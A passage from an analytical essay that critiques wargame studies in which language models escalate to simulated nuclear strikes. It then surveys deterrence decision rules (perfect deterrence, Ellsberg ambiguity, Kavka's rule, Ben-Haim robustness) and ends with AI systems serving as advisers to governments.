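Payne also asked the models to rate their confidence as high, medium or low instead of giving a probability. But a leader deciding whether to strike in Ellsberg's model needs to know the probability of an attack, even when another event is more likely. In one game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's empty threats might hide a move toward a strategic strike, then forecast a nuclear threat. Payne treats this as a failure to act on a danger the model had identified, but a player who gives an attack a 20% chance and a threat an 80% chance should also forecast the threat, because it is the most likely action.

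Gemini's forecast of 350 was better than the result of that game suggests. GPT-5.2 chose a final warning (950), which is a kind of threat, and a random accident built into the simulation turned it into all-out war. The forecast was still at least 600 points too low on the ladder.

### What nuclear use in the simulation reveals

At least one side reached the level of a tactical nuclear strike (450 on the ladder) in 20 of the 21 games, and at least one side threatened cities in 16. A few of the 20 may not have included a strike, because threats against cities rank above 450 and a side could reach that level by threat alone. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, twice because an accident escalated GPT-5.2's choice and once because Gemini chose it. After one side took an action at any nuclear level, including threats, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the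 eight options for conceding.

Payne concludes that the taboo against using nuclear weapons did little to restrain the models, but the prompts strongly favored escalation. In the scenario in which Gemini chose all-out war, Payne told both players that whoever struck first would probably survive and that failing to act first meant certain destruction. In Ellsberg's terms, this sets q, the probability of being attacked while waiting, close to 1, and makes striking first better than being struck. Anyone who believed the prompt would have a reason to attack, however high their critical risk. In other prompts, Payne warned that backing down would make allies defect, or that the side with less territory at the deadline would lose everything. Under the simulation's rules, the side that escalates further also gains territory, and a large enough gain wins the game.

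The clearest change in behavior came with deadlines. Without one, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models, and its median peak on the ladder was 175, which means moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. With one, it won six of eight games and its median peak was 900. Payne suggests that training on human feedback gave the model a preference for restraint that time pressure can override, but says he can't prove this from outside OpenAI. He also can't fully isolate the effect of the deadline, because the games with deadlines used different scenarios.

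The same utilities could explain both GPT-5.2's restraint and its escalation. Suppose it behaves as if holding its ground had a utility of 0, nuclear escalation −70 and defeat −100. If many turns remain and restraint seems to carry a 50% chance of defeat, restraint has an expected utility of −50 and is better than escalation. On the last turn of a losing game, restraint means certain defeat, so escalation is better. GPT-5.2 also tended to expect too little aggression, which would make restraint look safer than it was. As with the attackers in Signorino and Tarar's crises, we can't tell from the actions alone whether a player dislikes escalation or underestimates its opponent.

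### Whether a model's answers are coherent

Researchers can question a language model as many times as they like, which leaders will never allow. A researcher could present Ellsberg's choice between striking and waiting to a model, varying the stated chance of being attacked from 1% to 99% and repeating the question a hundred times at each value. The model's critical risk for that wording would be the chance at which it strikes half the time.

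The important step is to repeat the procedure with different wording. If the first version gives 0.70 and the second 0.40, no single set of utilities describes the model's choices, and more questioning would only measure the two conflicting answers more precisely. Neither Payne nor Pham and colleagues ran this test, but they report or cite much related evidence, and most of it suggests that many models would fail.

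In one trial with Qwen2.5-7B, Pham and colleagues replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q and set the same race in different stories. The choice of story changed the model's moves when P stood for safe, but not when Q did. This result is a poor guide to stronger models, since Qwen had again failed to keep track of the game. But Pham and colleagues also cite experiments by Herr and others in which reversing the order of the options changed models' choices in the Stag Hunt and the prisoner's dilemma. Robinson and Burden found that choices in the prisoner's dilemma varied substantially with the story's topic and characters.

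Multiplying all of a player's utilities by the same positive number should leave every choice unchanged, but work that Pham and colleagues cite found that models changed how often they cooperated when researchers scaled a game's payoffs. A person playing for money could do the same and still be consistent, because the hundredth pound may be worth less to them than the first. For a model that receives no money, the change suggests that the numbers in the prompt are not functioning as utilities.

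Payne also cites his own 2025 analysis, which found that prospect theory describes some of the risky choices language models make. According to prospect theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, so describing the same outcome differently can reverse their choice. Models may have picked up this pattern from human writing. If so, their inconsistency partly resembles that of people, who can fail the standard gamble for the same reason.

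A model may not act on the beliefs it states. In repeated games that Akata and colleagues gave to language models, a model could predict its opponent's pattern without immediately acting on the prediction. Asking for the prediction before the move improved coordination and scores, so the question changes the behavior that the answer is meant to explain.

Payne's procedure may have had a similar effect. He put each forecast in the decision prompt and required the model to explain its choice in relation to the forecast. He did not run the same games without forecasts, so we can't tell how much the procedure changed the models' moves.

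A mismatch between a model's announcement and its action doesn't show that its private beliefs are incoherent, because the announcement is aimed at the opponent and can be a bluff. At low levels of conflict, Claude Sonnet 4's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time. At the middle levels, which run from a demonstration explosion to a tactical nuclear strike, 70% of its actions went further than it had announced.

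### What the games say about governments

The race experiment shows how people respond to a rival's move when £2 is at stake. If it holds up in a registered test, the most useful result for AI policy would be that unsafe moves provoke unsafe moves in return. But a setback in the experiment hurts only the player who suffers it, whereas the catastrophes in AI race models usually hurt everyone. A person who accepts a private risk might take more care when the risk is shared, or less care because a reckless rival could cause the disaster anyway.

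The stakes in Payne's games are closer to those a government faces, but they are fictional. The results also vary greatly with the choice of model. In a scenario about a dispute that tests an alliance, GPT-5.2 played against itself for 40 turns without going beyond talk of nuclear weapons. In the same scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini reached threats against cities and finished in 16 turns. To predict what a government would do, we would have to know which model resembles it, and we can't learn that from the games.

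Payne acknowledges that simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against human reasoning. Lamparth and colleagues made one such comparison in 2024 by giving language models and national security experts the same crisis between the United States and China. Payne reports that the models were significantly more aggressive, depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scenario, and could not represent meaningful differences between opponents. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes the results more mildly, quoting the finding that the models "can be more aggressive". Even an exact match would only calibrate the models to how experts play a wargame, without the real risk of deaths.

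### AI systems as advisers

The evidence is more direct when the question is how AI systems would advise a government, because the model is then the subject of the study, not a stand-in for someone else. Payne (2026) gives this as a reason for the research in *Shall we play a game?*, noting that models are starting to support human strategists, though he doesn't expect anyone to hand launch decisions to a chatbot.

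When a model advises officials, its sensitivity to wording is itself a finding. If adding a deadline to the prompt changes the advice from holding back to striking, the official who wrote the prompt has partly decided the answer, perhaps without noticing. The language of the prompt may matter too. Payne ran all his games in English, and *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* investigates whether the cultural associations of another language, such as Japanese, can make models more restrained. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) goes beyond escalation and also tests models on the spread of nuclear weapons and arms control. Such tests need to be repeated for each new model, and Payne expected newer versions to soon replace the ones he used.

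An official could also state the government's own preferences in the prompt instead of relying on those the model learned in training. The prompt might say that the government would approve a strike only if the chance of being attacked were above 90%, and ask the model only to estimate that chance and compare it with the threshold. The government would still have to know its own critical risk. The model would also have to get the arithmetic right, and including a verified calculation in the prompt may help. In the audit by Pham and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy was 52% without such a calculation and 76% with one.

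## Deterrence models that work without exact numbers

Few governments could state their own critical risk, and none can be sure of a rival's. In 1992, Anatol Rapoport wrote that the difficulty of workably defining utility and subjective probability becomes "insuperable in the context of nuclear deterrence". Ben-Haim quotes this remark in a review of the field in *Uncertainty and Deterrence*. Ben-Haim is one of several theorists who have looked for conclusions that need less information.

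A deterrence model can rank options without exact probabilities. Suppose a state faces a nuclear-armed rival and can either deter it, by keeping nuclear weapons and threatening to retaliate, or disarm. In this hypothetical case, deterring leads to nuclear war with probability p and otherwise preserves the state's peace and independence. If the state disarms, the rival dominates it with probability q and otherwise leaves it alone. Peace has a utility of 0, domination −40 and nuclear war −100. Deterring then has an expected utility of −100p and disarming −40q, so deterring is better if q is more than 2.5 times p. If p is 5% and q is 50%, deterring has an expected utility of −5 and disarming −20.

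### Using only the order of preferences

*Perfect Deterrence* (Zagare and Kilgour 2000) develops a theory whose simplest results don't use probabilities or the sizes of differences between utilities. In one of its games, a challenger accepts the status quo or makes a demand. After a demand, the defender concedes or resists. If the defender resists, the challenger backs down or fights. "Perfect" refers to the requirement that players choose rationally at every decision point, even one that play never reaches, so analysts solve the game by working backward from the last decision.

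In *Perfect Deterrence Theory*, a later summary, Zagare solves three versions of this game using ranks from 4 to 1. This table lists each order from best to worst.

| Version | Challenger's order | Defender's order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| War doesn't frighten the challenger | Defender concedes, war, status quo, challenger backs down | Status quo, challenger backs down, war, defender concedes | War |
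| Neither side would choose war over giving in | Defender concedes, status quo, challenger backs down, war | Status quo, challenger backs down, defender concedes, war | Status quo |
| Only the challenger would choose war over giving in | Defender concedes, status quo, war, challenger backs down | Status quo, challenger backs down, defender concedes, war | Defender concedes |

When neither side would choose war, the challenger would back down at the last step. The defender knows this and would resist, so the challenger makes no demand. When only the challenger would choose war, the defender expects it to fight and concedes, so the challenger gets what it demands without a war.

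Zagare calls a threat capable if carrying it out would leave the other side worse off than the status quo, and credible if the player making it would rather carry it out than give in. He concludes that deterrence needs a capable threat but doesn't always need a credible one. In the second row, the defender would rather concede than fight, yet deterrence works because the challenger would rather back down than fight.

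The result about capable threats holds whatever probability the challenger assigns to the defender resisting. A challenger that prefers war to the status quo gains by making a demand if the defender concedes, and it also gains if the defender resists, because it can then fight.

Suppose disarming would leave the state in our example unable to resist any demand. Keeping its weapons is then at least as good as disarming in all three versions. In the first, it fights a war it prefers to conceding; in the second, it keeps the status quo; and in the third, it concedes, as it would have without weapons. More generally, an armed defender can still concede, so having the option to resist can't hurt it in this game.

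But our state ranks domination above war, so only the last two rows apply to it, and neither ends in war. The players know both sides' preferences exactly, so they never fight by mistake. Keeping the weapons is the better choice in the ordinal model partly because the model sets p to zero. In this model, the challenger also cannot strike first out of fear, which was the danger in Ellsberg's first-strike model.

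### When players are unsure of each other

Zagare and Kilgour solve each of their games again for players who don't know each other's preferences. Let b be the probability, in the defender's view, that a challenger who has made a demand would fight. If facing down the challenger has a utility of −10 for our state, it resists when

−10 × (1 − b) − 100 × b > −40

which means when b is below 1/3. If domination had a utility of −70 instead, the limit would be 2/3. The order of the four outcomes is the same in both cases, so ranks can't tell us whether the state would resist a challenger that it thinks is 50% likely to fight. We would need a standard gamble again.

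War is now possible, because the state may resist and turn out to be wrong. If it thinks b is 0.2, it resists, expecting a utility of −28 compared with −40 for conceding. But if b is actually 0.6, the expected utility of resisting is −64, and the state would have done better without its weapons. So the case for disarming in this game depends on how often armed states misjudge their rivals, and a list of preferences doesn't include that information.

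Even knowing the exact utilities and initial probabilities may not be enough to predict what happens. Suppose that 60% of the challengers the state might face would fight, and that all of them prefer the status quo to both war and backing down. In one equilibrium, every challenger makes a demand, so b is 0.6, and the state concedes. In another, no challenger makes a demand, because the state would treat it as a probable bluff and resist. Bayes' rule doesn't exclude this belief, since no demands are made in that equilibrium.

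Zagare reports the same pattern in the theory's four models with incomplete information. An equilibrium in which nobody challenges the status quo always exists, but it is rarely the only one. This makes a long peace hard to explain. The belief that sustains the peace in our example is about a demand that no one makes, so we cannot learn it from the historical record.

Zagare also uses a belief to explain the Cuban missile crisis. He argues that it ended in compromise because Khrushchev had concluded, even before Kennedy announced the blockade, that the United States would remove the missiles by force if necessary. In the same model, a challenger that expects the other side to back down if pressed further will escalate. If the challenger is wrong, the result is all-out war, as Zagare thinks happened in 1914.

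Testing the theory also requires measuring utilities. According to Zagare, the political scientist Stephen Quackenbush found that the historical record generally supported the theory's predictions, but he first had to construct measures of the players' utilities. Zagare calls that "perhaps the most daunting precondition" for testing any theory of rational choice.

The theory's advice on arsenals shows how useful it can be to know only the order of a rival's preferences. Zagare holds that war must be destructive enough for a challenger to prefer the status quo, but that beyond a certain point extra destruction adds nothing to deterrence and can make a threat harder to believe. He therefore opposes very large arsenals. To apply this, a planner needs to know whether the rival would prefer the status quo to a war in which, say, 100 warheads reached its territory. Comparing these two outcomes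 is much easier than estimating the rival's point of indifference in a gamble, though the planner could still get it wrong.

### A range of probabilities instead of one

The state in our example might have some idea of p and q without being able to give exact values. Ellsberg's 1961 paper on ambiguity explains why a range may describe the state's beliefs better than any single number. He imagined an urn containing 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Their first choice suggests they think black is less likely than red, and their second suggests the reverse, so no single probability of black fits both.

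A set of probabilities does fit the choices Ellsberg described. There may be anywhere from 0 to 60 black balls, so the lowest possible chance of winning is 1/3 for red and 0 for black. For the other pair, it is 2/3 for "black or yellow" and 1/3 for "red or yellow". Someone who compares the lowest chances in each pair will make those choices. The general rule is to calculate each option's expected utility under every probability in the set, then choose the option whose lowest expected utility is highest.

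The table applies this to deterring and disarming, letting p and q take any values within their ranges.

| Range for p | Range for q | Deter | Disarm | Better at every value | Better at its worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 10% | 30% to 60% | −10 to −2 | −24 to −12 | Deter | Deter |
| 2% to 20% | 30% to 60% | −20 to −2 | −24 to −12 | Neither | Deter |
| 2% to 25% | 30% to 60% | −25 to −2 | −24 to −12 | Neither | Disarm |
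| 0% to 100% | 0% to 100% | −100 to 0 | −40 to 0 | Neither | Disarm |

In the top row, the state doesn't need exact probabilities, because deterring is better even with the least favorable figures. In the other rows, each option is better for some values, so the set alone doesn't settle the choice. The worst-case rule still does, but the choice changes when the upper limit for p rises from 20% to 25%. Instead of an exact probability of war, the state now has to name the highest probability it takes seriously, which may be just as hard.

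Published estimates don't supply that limit. According to *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, assessments of the likelihood of nuclear war range from zero to certainty. A state that allowed for all of them would be in the bottom row, where the rule leads it to disarm regardless of the evidence about its own rival.

Treating the two ranges as independent can also make the choice look unclear when one option is better throughout. Suppose the state is unsure only about how aggressive its rival is. With an aggressive rival, p is 20% and q is 90%, so deterring is worth −20 and disarming −36. With a mild one, p is 2% and q is 10%, so deterring is worth −2 and disarming −4. Deterring is better in both cases, even though its range of −20 to −2 overlaps with disarming's range of −36 to −4. The state should therefore check which values of p and q go together before it concludes that the evidence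 is too vague to settle the choice.

Ellsberg suggested a milder rule that takes a weighted average of an option's value on the best estimate and its worst value. The more confident the person is in the estimate, the more weight it gets. In the third row, suppose the best estimates are 5% for p and 50% for q. Deterring is then worth −5 on those estimates and −25 at worst, while disarming is worth −20 and −24, so deterring is better if the estimates get a weight of more than 1/16. The choice no longer depends on whether the upper limit is 24% or 25%, but the rule requires a number for confidence, which the state also has no obvious way to measure.

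### Kavka's rule for choosing between disasters

When nothing limits the probabilities, the worst-case rule becomes maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Nuclear war is worse than domination, so under maximin our state disarms, even if the chance of war is one in a billion and domination is almost certain.

In 1980, the philosopher Gregory Kavka described nuclear deterrence as a choice between a smaller risk of a graver disaster and a greater risk of a lesser one. He argued that neither maximin nor expected utility is a plausible guide to this choice, because maximin ignores how likely the disasters are and expected utility requires a reliable probability of nuclear war, which nobody has. Kavka proposed choosing the option with the lower chance of disaster. Under this rule, deterrence is permissible if it is less likely to lead to nuclear war than disarmament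 is to lead to domination, even for a utilitarian who counts the consequences for all humanity.

Under this rule, our state needs to know only that p is smaller than q, not the value of either or whether domination is worth −40 or −70. The rule is meant for cases in which every option carries a risk of disaster and no one can calculate reliable expected utilities, but it is still possible to judge which disaster is more likely.

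The disasters also have to be of similar size, or Kavka's rule can recommend a much worse option. If war is N times as bad as domination, expected utility favors deterring only when q is more than N times p. With our utilities, N is 2.5. If p is 30% and q is 50%, Kavka's rule favors deterring, although deterring has an expected utility of −30 and disarming has −20. If domination were nearly as bad as war, Kavka's rule and expected utility would disagree only when p and q were nearly equal.

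In *Immoral Risks*, the philosopher Douglas Lackey (1985) recalls arguing that a two-sided nuclear war arising from deterrence would kill at least fifteen times as many people as a one-sided attack after the United States disarmed. He did not believe that deterrence made nuclear war fifteen times less likely, so he concluded that a utilitarian should reject deterrence. Kavka's rule would not take this difference in deaths into account.

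The two arguments compare slightly different things. Lackey's figure is a ratio of deaths in two kinds of nuclear attack, while Kavka's lesser disaster is domination. A person who thinks domination would be almost as bad as nuclear war can accept Lackey's death tolls and still side with Kavka. To decide between the arguments, we need at least a rough idea of how bad domination would be, which Kavka's rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

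In a later book, *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, Kavka says that a great deal is at stake if the outcomes of different options differ enormously in utility, even when nobody can calculate the options' expected utilities. This is a sensible way to recognize an important decision without probabilities, but it doesn't show which option is safer.

### Whether we can rank the risks

Kavka's rule still requires ranking probabilities, and we may not be able to do that. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* warns that we often don't know whether a proposed measure, such as reducing nuclear arsenals, would do more good than harm. If experts can't tell whether fewer weapons would make war more or less likely, they may also be unable to tell whether war under deterrence is more likely than domination after disarmament.

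The ranking is easier to trust when the estimates are far apart. If the state's best guesses are 5% for p and 50% for q, the ranking would still hold if p were really 40%, eight times the guess. A state that guesses 10% for p and 12% for q has little reason to trust the order. But judging how far apart the estimates are requires the rough numbers that the rule was meant to avoid.

The state also has to count every disaster that each option might bring. A disarmed state might suffer a nuclear attack as well as domination, and an armed state might give in to a threat and end up dominated anyway. If deterring carries a 5% chance of war and a 50% chance of domination, and disarming carries the same chance of domination but no chance of war, disarming has the lower chance of disaster.

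Kavka's own example in the book shows how this could happen. He describes a nation that needs the threat of retaliation to protect itself, but would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate if attacked, because retaliation would kill millions of innocent people. The nation fears that leaks or spies would expose a bluff. Kavka argues that a rational and morally good agent in this position can't form the intention to retaliate. The nation's chance of being dominated while armed therefore depends partly on what its rival believes about its conscience, and no one can rank the disasters without judging what the rival believes.

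In *Catastrophic Risk*, Stefánsson distinguishes three cases: we have numerical probabilities, we know only which events are more likely than others, or we know neither. Kavka's rule is suited to the second case and gives no answer in the third.

### How wrong an estimate can be

Ben-Haim thinks that ignorance and deception may make it impossible to know the probabilities or even to list everything that could happen. He therefore proposes that planners first decide the worst outcome they could tolerate, then choose the most robust option. An option's robustness is how wrong the planner's understanding could be before the option's worst outcome became intolerable.

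Ben-Haim uses amounts of damage and no probabilities, but the definition also works for our example. Take the best estimates of 5% for p and 50% for q. The state has less experience of how nuclear wars begin than of how strong countries treat weak ones, so suppose that for each unit of error, written h, p may be up to 10 percentage points higher than estimated and q up to 5 points higher. The worst expected losses are then

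Deter: 5 + 10h

Disarm: 20 + 2h

Robustness is the value of h at which the loss reaches the largest tolerable amount.

| Largest tolerable loss | Robustness of deterring | Robustness of disarming |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.0 | None, since it fails even if the estimate is right |
| 22 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 30 | 2.5 | 5.0 |

A state that can't tolerate a loss above 22 should deter, but one that can tolerate a loss of 30 should disarm, even though its best estimates make disarming look four times as bad as deterring. Ben-Haim calls this kind of choice an innovation dilemma. The option that looks better is also more uncertain, so it may turn out worse, just as a promising new technology might fail in ways nobody has foreseen.

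His main example is Israel's decision to start the Six-Day War. In February 1960, Egypt moved two divisions into the Sinai desert, then withdrew them and claimed a political victory. In May 1967, it moved forces into Sinai again, and many Israelis at first thought this was another demonstration. If they were right, waiting was better, because attacking would start an unnecessary war. But the Arab deployment was far larger than in 1960, and if Egypt struck first at Israel's few vulnerable airfields, Israel might be unable to repel an invasion on three fronts.

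The consequences of attacking seemed less uncertain. Israeli commanders expected a quick success, which would reduce the need for foreign help. On June 4, 12 of 14 cabinet ministers voted to attack the next morning. Ben-Haim claims only that they could have reasoned in terms of robustness, not that they did. In his analysis, deterrence can fail even when both sides' best information favors peace, because a government may choose war if its outcome is more certain to be bearable.

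Uncertainty can make war more or less likely, depending on what a government is uncertain about. The loss at which war becomes the more robust option falls when the government becomes less sure what will happen if it waits, and rises when it becomes less sure how a war would go. A new weapon often increases both kinds of uncertainty, and Ben-Haim says his analysis can't determine which effect is larger.

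### The starting estimate

The recommendation from Ben-Haim's method depends on the starting estimates. With a largest tolerable loss of 22, deterring is acceptable until p reaches 22%, and disarming until q reaches 55%. These limits depend only on the utilities and the tolerable loss, but an option's robustness also depends on how far its limit is from the starting estimate. If the estimate for p is 15% instead of 5%, the robustness of deterring drops from 1.7 to 0.7. The robustness of disarming remains 1.0, so the recommendation changes from deterring to disarming.

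This is a serious objection because Ben-Haim recommends the method for cases where the estimates may be badly wrong. An option can have a wide margin around a poor estimate and still fail at the true value. The choice of option also depends on the assumed rates of error. If q could be wrong by only 2 points per unit of h instead of 5, disarming would have a robustness of 2.5 and be the better choice at a tolerable loss of 22, even with the original estimates.

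Ben-Haim might reply that his graphs are schematic and that he doesn't expect analysts to put numbers on them. He presents them as an aid to "judgment and deliberation". Leaving out numbers avoids false precision, but it also limits what the method can recommend. A planner may learn that waiting could be the riskier option without learning whether it is. Repeating the comparison from several starting estimates would help. If deterring is more robust from every estimate that informed people defend, the planner can rely on that result without knowing which estimate is right. Some conclusions about AI races similarly hold for every plausible choice of inputs.

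### Models as advice

Roy Lindelauf, a researcher at the Netherlands Defence Academy, defended game theory in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Algorithmic Age* (2020). He argued that its models are prescriptive and help people think about deterrence. They don't describe how leaders decide, so evidence that leaders rarely calculate expected utilities does not refute them.

This is a convincing answer to that evidence, because a rule for addition is no worse when people make mistakes in applying it. Ben-Haim concluded nearly the opposite from Achen and Snidal's claim that leaders need only behave as if they made the calculations. He thought this made game theory useful to historians and political scientists describing past behavior, but less useful to someone making a decision.

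Treating a model as advice makes one part of the measurement problem easier. The adviser can ask the government what it wants, and the government has less reason to lie to its own adviser than to a rival. But advice to one player has to include a forecast of what the other will do. If a state keeps its weapons because a rational rival would back down, it needs the actual rival to back down. The right evidence for that forecast is how leaders make decisions in practice.

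The test is stricter if software is to compute the advice. For the choice between deterring and disarming, an official would have to enter the following:

| Method | Inputs |
|---|---|
| Expected utility | p, q, and how bad war is compared with domination |
| Order of preferences | Each side's ranking of the four outcomes, assuming that both sides know both rankings |
| Worst case over a set | The limits of p and q, which values go together, and how bad war is compared with domination |
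| Kavka's rule | Which option has the lower chance of disaster, and whether the disasters are of similar size |
| Robustness | Starting estimates, rates of error, the largest tolerable loss, and how bad war is compared with domination |

An official working through the problem on paper can leave an input blank and see how far the argument goes. A program that has to print "deter" or "disarm" needs a value for that input, so a programmer may supply a default, such as −40 for domination, and the official who reads the answer may never learn that the default determined it. Kavka's rule needs the least information, but a program that took only which disaster was likelier as its input would hide the assumption about how bad the disasters are.

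Lindelauf's defense is strongest for software that leaves the missing judgment to its user. The program could print the condition for keeping the weapons instead of recommending a policy. The condition is that domination after disarmament must be more than N times as likely as war under deterrence, where N is how many times worse war would be than domination. An official who believes that war would be ten times as bad and has a 6% chance of happening under deterrence would see that keeping the weapons requires a chance of domination above 60%. If she had put that chance at 50%, she would have to revise one of her estimates or accept that they favor disarming.
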